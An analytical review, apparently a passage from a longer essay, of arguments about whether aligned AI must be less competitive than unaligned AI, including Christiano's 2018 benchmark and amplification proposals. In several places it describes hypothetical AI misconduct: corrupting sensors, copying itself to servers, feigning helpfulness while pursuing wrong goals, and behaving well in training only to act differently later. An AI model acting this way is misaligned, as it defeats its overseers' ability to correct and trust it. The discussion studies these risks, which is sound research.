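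Fox's distinction is more useful for the question of competitiveness. He asks readers to imagine a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. It computes the same function as the fast version, so Rice's theorem doesn't distinguish between them, even though people would pay less for the slow one. The theorem doesn't cover speed or running cost, so without a further theorem about resources, it can't show that aligned AI is slower or more expensive than unaligned AI.

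### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, come closer to a result about competitiveness, because they prove that a desirable kind of system must fail at something people can do. They consider systems that either solve a given problem or abstain by answering "don't know", and they define three properties:

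- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system has all three properties. One of the tasks they use is program verification. The system, called A, reads a program and must say whether it is "well-behaved", meaning that it always stops.

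The simple version of the proof assumes that A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that queries A about the program itself, then runs forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops at once if A gives any other answer. They call it the Gödel program, after Kurt Gödel, who used a similar self-reference to show that rich enough mathematical systems contain truths they can't prove.

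| A's answer about its Gödel program | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Runs forever | A is wrong |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | A is wrong |
| "Don't know" | Stops | A makes no false claim |

If A is accurate, it has to abstain. But people who trust A can solve the problem that A can't, by reasoning about the case from outside. They know that A never makes a false claim, so it can't have answered "well-behaved", and therefore the program stops.

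The table shows that this does not put honest systems at a disadvantage to dishonest ones. If A gives up accuracy, it can answer "well-behaved" or "not well-behaved", but either answer would be false.

If people stop trusting A to be accurate, they may lose their short proof that the Gödel program stops, but A's answer stays the same. In the simple version they don't need trust, because A always finishes. Anyone can run the Gödel program, and a record of the run is a proof of what it does. So no system of this simple type has human-level reasoning as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, regardless of whether it is accurate or trusted.

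An unaligned rival, U, is also a program, so it too has a Gödel program. U can solve A's Gödel program by running A and reading its output. A can likewise solve U's, as long as the two systems don't wait for each other. Each system fails on a problem that the other can solve, and neither gains an advantage.

#### The full version

The general proof allows A to run forever or vary its answers. The Gödel program now takes two inputs: another program P, and a record of a run of A on P. If the record is genuine and A judged P to be well-behaved, the Gödel program runs P on those same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it just stops. If A is accurate, every program that it calls well-behaved does stop, so the Gödel program always stops too. But an accurate A can't call the Gödel program well-behaved. If it did, one could run the Gödel program on its own code and the record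 of A's run on it. The output would then have to be "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible.

An inaccurate system can sometimes be right about the Gödel program. Suppose the system wrongly calls some other program well-behaved. The Gödel program may then get stuck running that program, which makes "not well-behaved" the correct answer for the Gödel program. The system's mistake changed the correct answer but didn't make the system better at verification.

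Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop within T steps, but an accurate system needs almost T steps to answer whether it does. The problem therefore isn't limited to infinite running times. Again, a careless system that answers sooner is wrong, because the program does the opposite of what the system predicts.

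A less careful system does better in only one case, a result about randomised systems. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if the probability with which it gives an answer is within 0.25 of the probability that the answer is true. They construct a program that queries the system many times about whether the program will halt, and runs forever if the system seems to answer "halts" at least half the time. A calibrated system can never answer "halts" about this program, though the program halts with a probability of at least 99%. A system that ignores calibration could answer "halts" 40% of the time, and those answers would nearly always be right. This is a real advantage, but the problem is very contrived. The advantage is also unrelated to alignment, since an aligned system could ignore calibration too if its operators preferred a guess to no answer.

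The theorem covers every programmed system, but it compares accurate systems with inaccurate ones, and accuracy in this sense is much stricter than alignment. An aligned system can make mistakes, and a system that never makes a false claim could still pursue goals of its own.

Accuracy matters to alignment when people use an AI to check whether other programs are safe. Panigrahy and Sharan show that an accurate checker must abstain on at least one harmless program, so cautious operators may reject something they could have used. But in their construction, the program turns harmful if the checker approves it, so a less cautious checker does no better. They also say that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

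### Five barriers that do not hold up

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. It presents five mathematical barriers: safe AIs are too rare to find, too hard to check, impossible to learn from data, and too complex to store, and safety conflicts with capability. The result about checking is sound. Yao turns any logical formula into an AI that is safe only if the formula is always true. Confirming that an AI is unsafe is easy once someone has found a bad input, but ruling out all bad inputs can be as hard as the hardest problems of this type. Like Rice's theorem, though, this result is about checking arbitrary systems in the worst case, and developers can avoid those cases by building systems that are easy to check.

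Several of the other proofs contain mistakes. For example, Yao claims that safe networks have "measure zero", which means that a network with randomly chosen settings has zero probability of being safe. He defines a safety margin and calls a network safe if its margin is at least some threshold. He then argues that an arbitrarily small change to any safe network can push its margin below the threshold. That can be true of a network exactly on the threshold. But if the threshold is 1 and a network has a margin of 3, a tiny change might only reduce the margin to 2.99. That network and all the networks close to it are safe, so the safe region has a volume greater than zero.

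Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 1%. If such policies had measure zero, there should have been none. However, the experiment uses a looser standard of safety than the theorem. Yao argues separately that results about perfect safety carry over to systems with a small error rate, but that proof works only if every AI that meets the loose standard also meets the strict one. Only the reverse is true, since an AI that errs less than once in a million cases also errs less than once in a thousand.

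According to another theorem, for any list of alignment techniques, there is an AI that none of them can align. A trivial counterexample is replacing the AI with a program that always gives the same safe answer, which makes every AI safe but useless. To exclude this technique, the theorem would have to require that a technique keep the AI useful, which would need a measure of usefulness.

Elsewhere Yao does introduce such a requirement, but measures capability by the size of the circuit that carries out the AI's computation. This is a poor measure, since a large circuit can be less useful than a small one. The proof built on it also fails. It uses an AI with a secret trigger, and Yao claims that finding an input that activates the trigger would take exponential work. But by Yao's own description, about half of all inputs activate it, so a tester who tried ten random inputs would fail to find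 one only about once in a thousand attempts.

Of the five barriers, only the conflict between capability and safety bears directly on competitiveness. Yao states as a theorem that training an already capable AI to be more capable generally makes it less safe. Yao supports this with a short sketch, arguing that capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. The sketch is an informal argument, not a proof, because it doesn't derive the conflict from definitions of capability and safety.

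### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He grants that one can in principle check a fixed, finite system that always halts, although the check may take too much computing to be feasible. But he argues that such a check isn't enough for an AI that rewrites itself, because nobody knows in advance which system it will become. One would have to certify safety across all possible finite systems, and Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no procedure can do this in general.

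This is correct about a general procedure. But developers only need an argument that covers the systems their AI could turn into, not a way to handle every safety condition on every finite system. A single argument can cover infinitely many systems, as the output filter shows.

Gumbau Mezquita's central theorem is about an AI that changes according to some update rule. He assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe both before and after the update. Under these assumptions, he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the update changes its safety status.

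The theorem holds under these assumptions, but the conclusions he draws from it don't follow. He concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no procedure can tell whether it will be safe after the next update. His own example contradicts this. A program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and the update makes it run forever on every input except 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know a program is safe now, we know without any computation that it will be unsafe afterwards. The undecidable question in the example is whether an arbitrary program is safe in the first place.

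Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. But suppose developers keep an output filter fixed and let the network behind it keep changing, provided that the network always halts. The judge still approves every output. The theorem doesn't apply, because no update can turn a safe version of this system into an unsafe one. He accepts something close to this near the end of the paper, where he says that restricting the permitted updates can keep the theorem from applying, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement.

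A further theorem shows that any checker that only looks at an AI's behaviour on a limited set of inputs can miss bad behaviour on the rest. This is a fair warning about testing, but it doesn't rule out checkers that also read the code. The paper extends the result to every checker that finishes in a finite time, on the grounds that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. However, a checker can sometimes tell from the code what a program will do without inspecting every input. For example, if a program ignores its input and always prints "no", one line of code is enough to establish its output for all inputs.

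Restricting self-modification could still make an AI much less competitive. An AI that may only make changes from an approved list could improve more slowly than one that may change anything. The theorem doesn't show how much slower, because it doesn't measure improvement, and the example update only makes programs worse.

An unaligned rival might not escape the problem either. If it wants its future versions to keep its goals, the same theorem applies, with "pursues the rival's goals" in place of "safe". The rival could skip the checks and accept the risk that a later version will work against it. That might give it a lead over a more careful competitor, but the size of the lead would depend on how long the checks take and how often unchecked changes go wrong.

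## Arguments that alignment must carry a cost, and replies

A more general argument holds that alignment does not have to put an AI at a disadvantage, at least in principle. It starts from a claim about which minds are possible.

### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's (2012) orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. An extremely intelligent AI could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

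People usually cite the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with great intelligence, as a warning that an AI won't become kind just by becoming clever. The thesis also implies that a highly intelligent AI could have the goal of doing what its operators want. That is why Dai accepted that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among possible minds.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any given goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to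 make a lot of paperclips, and they would do scientific research if it helped. An AI that simply wants paperclips could reason the same way without being paid.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to help its operators. If a well-paid consultant who doesn't care about a client can work out what would help, so can an AI that does care. Only the strong form supports competitiveness, because the weak form would be true even if every aligned AI were far too slow to compete.

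The strong form also has less support. Researchers can write down formulas for idealised agents that accept any goal, but these agents need impractical amounts of computing. According to Arbital, the most advanced of them in early 2017 needed time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it considered. If the time is 2^(2^n) steps, raising n from 5 to 10 raises the time from about 4 billion steps to about 10^308. Christiano objected in the comments that we can learn nothing about efficiency from agents with unlimited computing. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, even if the thesis only required an agent with an arbitrary goal to be half as efficient as the best.

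Christiano suggested several ways in which some goals might carry an unavoidable cost:

- An agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. Keeping them in line could take constant effort. An agent that only wants to expand its own influence might be able to skip some of that effort.
- Some useful algorithms may only be able to optimise what they sense directly, such as a reward signal. Redirecting them to anything else might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources.
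- Even fairly small pieces of an agent's behaviour may have to reflect its goals, so that an agent with complex goals has to do at least slightly more work.

These are only possibilities, and Christiano's broader point was that nobody really understands the matter yet. A constant fraction would be a linear overhead, but possibly a small one. He described a 5% loss of efficiency as regrettable but not catastrophic.

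### From a possible mind to one that people can build

Even the strong form is mostly about what Kokotajlo calls performance, or how well a finished agent works. Developers also have to find a way to produce that agent, train it, and check that they got the right one. The strong form leaves open how much this development costs and when the agent is ready.

An aligned AI might be hard to find but work just as well once found, much as the right combination for a safe can take a very long time to find but no longer to dial than a wrong one. If only one of a million possible combinations opens the safe, someone trying them at random needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If any of 10,000 combinations opened it, about 100 attempts would be enough. Developers don't search for AIs at random, but a developer who accepts any AI that gets the work done may still have a much easier search than one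 who also insists on alignment. Checking that an AI is aligned takes further work, because one that only pretends to be aligned may behave identically in every test.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent AI a chosen goal, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence. He expects an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, to be easier to build than one with human-like values.

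The orthogonality thesis also doesn't imply that every architecture can have every goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be direct functions of what it senses. It would be hard to modify it to pursue a goal like making enormous diamonds. If the cheapest way to build powerful AI used an architecture with a similar restriction, the thesis could be true and aligned AI could still be uncompetitive.

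*Orthogonality is expensive* gives a practical reason to expect such restrictions. Developers could build an AI with separate parts for its goal, its model of the world and its planning method, then change the goal without changing the rest. But planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computing. Developers save most of it by training a policy, which turns situations directly into actions. A policy trained for one goal may be very bad at pursuing another.

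This cost comes from being able to swap goals, not from any particular goal. If developers could train a policy for the right goal from the start, they would lose nothing. They would have to retrain much of the system if they discovered a mistake in the goal, but developers of unaligned AI have the same expense when they want to give it a new job.

A more radical objection is that intelligence and values can't be separated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is plausible for animals, but engineers don't have to build AI the way evolution built animals. And even if every intelligent system had values, those values could include cooperation with people, as they do in dogs, which also evolved.

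### Complex values

Dai's main argument for a cost is that an aligned AI has to be more complex than an unaligned one. Human values are complicated and partly unknown, while the goal of making paperclips is easy to describe. Dai expected the extra complexity to make an aligned AI harder to design, code, maintain and secure. Each time developers improve the AI, they risk losing its alignment to values that nobody has fully written down. And if the AI depends on a human controller, or on a long calculation of what humans value, attackers can target that dependence, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have.

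Christiano replied that he expected alignment to take some extra work but hoped the amount would be sublinear. Storing complex values, at least, should take little space. In the comments on Arbital, he imagined a system that devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage to its goals. For a system with a petabyte of storage, that would be a megabyte, about as much text as a long novel. A goal can also be indirect, such as wanting whatever is written in a particular envelope. But this doesn't answer Dai's worries about maintenance and security, which depend on how easily the values can go wrong rather than how much space they take up.

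Taylor tested Dai's argument with a deliberately crude plan. An AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, acquires as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years asks the people what to do next. Taylor knew the plan was unsatisfactory, not least because only the people in the box survive. But an AI following it would not need to know anything about ethics for a century, and Taylor asked whether such an AI would really be much less efficient than a paperclip maximiser.

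Dai thought the box of humans would be vulnerable. An AI can compare copies of itself, move to safer hardware and redesign its own software, but a box of humans can do none of this. Attackers might only need to get one manipulative message inside, and it would be hard to define "secure" in a way that covers a hundred years of new technology. Christiano answered that guarding the box seemed no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass on messages. Once people could run as software, they could use the same protections as the AI, so the extra risk would last only until then.

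The complexity of human values isn't enough to establish that alignment carries a large cost, because an AI may be able to leave the difficult questions about values to people, as in Taylor's plan. The AI would then need to understand what it means for people to stay safe and in control, which is probably easier than understanding ethics, though not trivial. The argument from complexity is weaker still for ordinary work. An assistant that books flights needs to know what the traveller wants and when to ask, but it doesn't need a theory of human values.

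### Giving up what makes an AI powerful

Another commenter in the thread, probably the machine learning researcher David Krueger, expected strong trade-offs between safety and performance and was surprised that most people didn't find them obvious. The commenter thought the most powerful AIs would be opaque agents with very few constraints. They would maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), model the world well, and have many ways to sense it and act on it. The commenter thought weakening any of these properties would very probably make an AI substantially less powerful.

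The best option in a restricted set can't be better than the best option in the full set, so someone who chooses only among aligned AIs can't do better than someone who chooses among all AIs. But the restricted choice can be just as good if the best AI happens to be aligned, and nearly as good if an aligned AI comes close to the best.

Some restrictions clearly do put aligned AI at a disadvantage. Testing uses staff and computing that could go into the next model, although some testing also improves the product. An AI that waits for human approval works more slowly. One without internet access or money can do less, and one that obeys the law has to pass up some effective plans.

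A few safety proposals go much further and give up properties on the commenter's list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to limit what the AI can do in the world and remove its drive to pursue goals. Such a system might be nearly as good at advising on scientific questions, but it would be a poor substitute for an agent that can run a company. It might also be easy to turn back into an agent. The same paper points out that even a language model with no further tuning can behave in a goal-directed way if the software around it supplies goals as text each time it acts. Someone who wanted the extra power could add that software, so Scientist AI would have to compete with an agent built on the same kind of model.

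Christiano largely accepted the commenter's list and questioned only the part about maximising utility. If this meant explicitly maximising some fixed function, he didn't see why it would make an agent more powerful. If it just meant being good at bringing about particular outcomes, he agreed that powerful AIs will do this, but denied that people would need new theory to recognise when such an agent is safe. He thought they could keep track of what the system was optimising and rule out that it was optimising to mislead them.

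This seems to me the right place to press the argument.

The commenter lists properties that a powerful AI would have, and the conclusion follows only if an aligned AI can't have them too. An opaque AI, for example, is harder to check, but it can still be aligned.

The commenter also argued that orthogonality has no bearing on how much work "value loading" (teaching an AI human values and verifying that it has learned them) takes. Nobody knew how to do this or had clear criteria for success, and competition made time spent on it a disadvantage. That is a good reason to expect a delay, but only the verification would clearly have to be repeated for each new system.

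### Plans that nobody understands

Christiano described a dilemma of his own in a podcast interview. He imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such plans, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them, all of which would still be available to a competitor who approves everything.

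Approving an accelerator design may be sensible, because a bad design probably just wastes money. Trial and error is much more dangerous if a failure can't be reversed, or if a plan can appear to succeed while giving the AI more control.

Christiano hopes to solve this problem with iterated amplification, the general approach that includes imitative amplification. He hopes that a person assisted by several copies of the AI will always understand more than the AI they are judging, and could follow the argument about physics even if no person could do so alone. This requires breaking hard problems into easier ones and keeping small errors in alignment from growing from one round to the next.

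Taylor's post explains why close oversight may not take too much human time. People can spend a whole day on a decision that took the AI one second, provided they do this for only a small fraction of decisions. Suppose an AI makes a million one-second decisions, which takes it about 12 days, and people spend a day on each of ten of them. If it later makes ten million decisions and people still need to review only ten, the human time spent per decision falls by a factor of ten.

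It is hard to choose which ten of the million decisions to review. If one of the million is catastrophic, ten chosen at random have only a 0.001% chance of including it. So the AI would have to recognise when it might be wrong and ask for help. Taylor cites KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a theoretical method, as a clean but impractical demonstration that this is possible.

### Between 0.1% and 1000%

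Christiano accepted that alignment has some cost, since people were already spending time on it, but he asked the sceptical commenter how large that cost was. Building an aligned system might take 1000% more work, or 10%, or 0.1%, and he didn't see why it was obvious that the figure was nearer 100% than 1%. He found both 1000% and 0.1% quite plausible for the added cost of running the system. On a $10 billion project, those percentages would add $100 billion and $10 million respectively.

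None of the arguments above narrows this range much. Dai's point about complexity, the commenter's point about restrictions and Christiano's own dilemma are all reasons to expect a cost greater than zero, but an aligned system that costs 0.1% more is competitive by any reasonable standard.

Christiano guessed that the overhead is sublinear, because he hadn't seen a strong argument that it is linear. He thought the problem with searching over a learned model of human judgement might still provide one, although similar obstructions had turned out to be surmountable. In the comments on Arbital, he also warned that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%.

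### Work that every developer has to do

The cost of alignment is a disadvantage only to the extent that developers of unaligned AI avoid it, and they can't avoid all of it because they also need systems that do what they ask. Christiano said in the podcast interview that some machine learning researchers object to calling this "safety" because they see it as simply part of building good AI, and he was happy to agree. He expected that as robots improved, the difficulty of telling them what to do would increasingly limit their usefulness. A company that sells household robots has to solve that problem whether or not it worries about AI takeover.

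Suppose it costs $500 million to make an AI follow instructions reliably and another $50 million to make sure it isn't pursuing hidden goals. Someone could fairly describe all $550 million as spending on alignment, but a rival who skips only the second job saves just $50 million.

How much the work of aligned and unaligned developers overlaps depends on which failures developers and customers notice. If a robot cleans the wrong room, its maker has a commercial reason to fix it. But a video site can make money from an algorithm that keeps people watching, even if they would rather spend their time differently. People can usually train a weak AI for results that look good to them, but when an AI knows far more than they do, its results can look good without being good. An unaligned developer can stop once the results look good, so the overlap is probably smallest for the failures that most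 worry alignment researchers.

### Building successors

An unaligned AI that wants to keep its goals also has to pass them on to any more capable AI it builds. elifland and niplav call this the successor alignment problem in the Alignment Forum entry *Successor alignment*.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs have the same reasons as humans to fear more capable AIs. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might build a smarter AI to collect steel, and the new AI might begin to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. Copying that goal into the new AI doesn't necessarily help. If each AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes, the two compete for the same metal, and the smarter one has a reason to get rid of its maker. To avoid this, the maker would have to tie both AIs to a shared score.

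Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to recognise this danger before they know how to align a successor, and so to prefer waiting. He allows that some might solve alignment first, and that others might be able to improve themselves before they can see the risk. Some improvements also carry little risk, such as running the same program on more processors. The AI also may not get to decide, because developers already use AI models to help build the next ones, and a model's reluctance wouldn't necessarily stop them.

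Small risks also accumulate. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* gives the example of a method that works 99% of the time. After 100 rounds of self-improvement, the chance that the original goals survive is about 37% (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). For a 90% chance, each round would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

If an aligned AI and an unaligned one are both to keep their goals, both must devote resources to preserving them reliably. A simple goal might be easier to pass on than a complex one, which would give some unaligned AIs an advantage. Arbital treats special difficulties of this kind as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, so anyone who relies on the strong form of the thesis should expect the advantage to be small.

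A story in *Alignment Might Never Be Solved* illustrates the advantage of skipping the work of aligning a successor. A paperclip AI has a method for aligning its successor that takes two days. It then discovers rival AIs that experiment recklessly on themselves. Many of their successors don't work or have quite different goals, but some are improving so quickly that the paperclip AI has only two hours before it falls behind for good. The times are invented, so the story doesn't show how large the advantage is. It does show that the advantage goes to AIs that are careless about their goals, not to all unaligned AIs. The paperclip AI is unaligned but loses ground because it is careful about its goals, as an aligned AI would also have to be.

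One reader replied that if messy models are too hard to align, nobody has to build them. The post's author answered that using only models that are easy to interpret is a kind of tax, and that it might take up a nonzero share of total resources for a very long time. Another reader expected some of this tax to disappear, because sparse models, which lack most connections, can be both faster to run and easier to inspect.

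## What it would take to show that aligned AI can compete

General arguments leave open whether alignment would put an AI at a negligible disadvantage, a prohibitive one, or something in between. To narrow this down, Christiano proposed taking the most powerful kind of AI that people know how to build and trying to design an aligned version that is just as good. If that works, aligned AI can compete with at least that kind of AI. If it fails and researchers can explain why, they learn which source of the AI's power they can't yet use safely.

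### Matching the strongest rival

Christiano's posts and Taylor's summary together give a procedure:

1. Choose a benchmark, meaning the most capable AI design in view, whether or not it is safe.
2. Work out what makes it capable and how it could do harm.
3. Look for an aligned version that is capable for the same reason.
4. Compare the two on quality, cost and timing.
5. If the aligned version falls short, find the source of power it lacks and try to add it, or find an obstruction that explains why nobody can.
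6. When a stronger design appears, start again with that one.

It is hard to make the aligned version's capability come from the same source as the original's. If a design is strong because it searches through millions of possible plans, a safe system that picks from ten plans written by people doesn't count as an aligned version of it.

Researchers hope to develop a recipe that can turn whatever a research programme produces into a competitive aligned AI with only sublinear overhead. A recipe that relies on a hand-written scoring rule would probably fail this test. A roughly correct rule may work for a weak system, but a stronger one will find its errors, so engineers will have to keep rewriting the rule as systems improve.

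Success against a benchmark is only provisional evidence that aligned AI can compete, because the benchmark is a substitute for the best AI that people could build. Nobody can measure that AI, and people may have overlooked a better design.

### Why aim for no disadvantage at all

In a post on Arbital, Christiano wrote that society could probably cope if aligned AI cost 10% more than unaligned AI, or even twice as much. He still thought researchers should aim for no lasting disadvantage.

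His reason is that people can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but find it very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive method will fall behind. For example, a method that forbids some training technique is obviously not competitive in general, but the size of the loss depends on how important the technique becomes. A safety rule from 2015 that banned training on text nobody had checked would have made little difference at the time, but a few years later it would have ruled out large language models. Christiano suspected that many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies would turn out to be completely impractical.

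Christiano was equally wary of methods that need continual new research to keep up with more capable systems. That might be fine if the research stays cheap, but people can easily be too optimistic about that. If someone expected faster computers to make alignment easier, he wanted them to explain how the extra computing would help. A precise enough explanation would itself be a proposal that works at any scale.

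The standard is meant to keep researchers disciplined, not to estimate what society needs, so if a method narrowly misses it, that is not evidence that aligned AI cannot compete with unaligned AI.

### Paying for careful oversight only occasionally

Christiano also used the Arbital post to argue that thorough supervision doesn't have to make an AI expensive. He considered an agent that takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly. A careful rating might take hours and hundreds of questions to AI assistants, but the agent needs these ratings only in training and can act immediately once trained.

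Let V(*a*) be how good an action *a* really is, and A(*a*) the overseer's rating. Christiano's condition is that, for every action and any evidence *e* the agent might have, the two have the same expected value:

𝔼[A(*a*) | *e*] = 𝔼[V(*a*) | *e*]

An agent that maximises the expected rating then makes the same choices as one that maximises what people care about. The overseer can still make mistakes, provided the agent can't predict them. This condition is hard to meet when the agent knows more than its overseer, so Christiano gives the overseer a lot of time and help.

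Collecting the ratings still costs money. Christiano suggests giving the agent a cheap reward R in every trial, such as how much it earned, and consulting the overseer in only a random fraction ε of trials. In those trials the agent gets an additional reward of (A − R)/ε. On average it receives

R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A,

which is the careful rating.

For example, suppose an action earns a cheap reward of 0.8, but a careful overseer would rate it 0.7. If ε is 1%, the agent usually receives 0.8, and once in a hundred trials it also receives a correction of −10, so the average is 0.7. If a careful rating costs 50 times as much as an ordinary trial, the ratings add 50% to the cost of training. Lowering ε to 0.01% reduces the added cost to 0.5%, but the correction becomes −1,000 and the standard deviation of the reward rises from about 1 to about 10, so the agent needs many more trials to learn.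 Rating trials only occasionally therefore saves money only if the cheap reward is already nearly right, or if developers can train another model to predict the overseer's ratings and use its predictions in place of R.

Christiano concludes from this that if people could build an aligned AI only 10% as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it to oversee a more efficient one. An aligned AI too inefficient to compete might therefore be enough to produce one that can compete.

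The argument has a gap, because an agent with other goals might earn the same ratings in training and behave differently later.

### The 2018 benchmark

In March 2018, Christiano described one of the benchmarks he had in mind. It uses roughly the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game and what counts as winning. An AI acting in the real world has neither, so the benchmark has to learn both. It has three parts, which train at the same time:

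- **A world model** learns to predict what the AI will observe after each of its actions.
- **A reward model** learns to predict how people would score a sequence of actions and predicted observations. People score the sequences that currently look most promising to the system.
- **A policy and a value function** guide a tree search, which explores many branching futures in the world model. The policy suggests actions to try, and the value function estimates how well things will go from there. Both then learn from the result of the search.

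Much of the benchmark's power comes from the loop between the search and the policy. The search finds a better action than the policy produced, the policy learns to produce that action without a search, and the next search starts from the improved policy. The system can also find plans that no person has thought of. Christiano thought that with very powerful networks, the system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively.

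He also thought it would go badly wrong, for two separate reasons.

One problem is that the system looks for plans that people will score highly. Once its plans are too complicated to follow, people can judge them only by the results they see through cameras and reports. It is often easier to change what a camera shows than to change the world. The AI might help an outside attacker corrupt a sensor, or copy itself to another server to do it. The system could find such a plan without anyone intending it, because a hidden attack on the sensors would score well.

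Changing what people score doesn't obviously help. People asked whether they are still in control can only report whether they seem to be in control. Scoring how good the outcome is would require them to judge the state of the whole world, perhaps far in the future.

The other problem would remain even if the scores were perfect. Many different networks would do well in training, and some of them would have the wrong goals. Christiano expected the policy and value function to end up with somewhat wrong goals and a desire to appear helpful because that serves those goals. Many AI systems might then start to pursue the wrong goals at the same time.

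His proposed version keeps the tree search. It would use iterated amplification to help the raters judge the plans themselves as well as the visible results. Developers would also combine several techniques to make the trained networks reliable. He listed three conditions for the result to be safe:

- On average, the reward function encourages behaviour that competes effectively and leaves the user in control.
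- No input leads the policy to choose an action because it is bad, or the value function to give a high estimate because earlier behaviour was bad.
- The reward function never scores behaviour more highly because it is bad.

Christiano had no final definition of "bad". His leading candidate was "incorrigible", which roughly means working against people's ability to correct the AI.

Only the condition about competing effectively can be met on average. A company can survive some poor decisions, so a reward function that is usually right may be good enough to compete. The other two must hold on every input, because a powerful search may find the one where the system fails.

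For this version to compete with the benchmark, amplification and the reliability techniques must add little overhead. The assisted raters must also recognise the good plans that the search finds, or the aligned version will lose much of the search's benefit.

### The translation problem

Amplification assumes that people can divide hard tasks into easier ones. OpenAI illustrates this with the task of defending a network of servers and routers. A person can separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might combine. Translation is harder to split, and in the thread with Dai, Christiano gave it as his example of an obstruction that might be insurmountable.

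A fluent speaker of two languages can often tell that a translation is wrong without being able to name the rule it breaks. Speakers seem able to use this knowledge only on whole sentences in context. If a system divides a sentence among many helpers who each see only a word or a point of grammar, none of them can use this knowledge. They can consult dictionaries and grammars, but their translation will probably be worse than one from the unsafe alternative, which searches for the whole translation with the best predicted rating.

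The helpers could see the whole sentence, but showing them only small pieces is safer. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. He hopes that a large group that breaks complex questions into simpler ones will be harder to attack than any of its members. He accepts that this approach loses some abilities and describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common queries. The system might recover the lost knowledge from outside sources, including human experts.

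Dai replied that the trade-off would then reappear with the experts. Consulting them in large chunks may corrupt them, and the system would then learn from the corrupted experts, while consulting them in small chunks doesn't give it all the information it needs. Dai also thought that people's sense of what it means to be helpful, and to leave someone else in control, may be as hard to put into words as a feel for language. In that case, splitting up tasks could make the system less aligned as well as less capable.

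*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues that a large group of simple, aligned agents may not be aligned as a whole. If the group understands something that no single member does, the members may in effect be running a powerful AI whose code they don't understand. The post compares this to John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Following the rules might produce a perfectly good meal order, but the person has no way to make it an order for food they like.

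In 2020, Christiano returned to the translation problem with a cleaner version, *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem*. In his example, a language model is trained on huge amounts of English and Klingon, with no translations between them, and nobody speaks both. The model probably understands both languages well enough to translate, but nobody can check its translations, so it isn't clear how to train it to give its best one. Christiano wrote that problems of this kind make MIRI's researchers "justifiably skeptical" that alignment of machine learning can work at any scale.

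Whether this is a disadvantage depends on the rival. A developer who ignores alignment can't check the Klingon either, so a customer who wants a translation is no better off with the unaligned product. Aligned AI is at a disadvantage when the rival is an AI acting for itself, because that AI can use what it knows without convincing anyone that it is right.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later offered prizes for ways to get a model to report what it has learned. The proposals involve training a "reporter" to answer people's questions about this. The reporter might translate what the model has learned directly into an answer, or it might predict what a human would say. People can't tell which of these the reporter is doing in cases where the human would be right.

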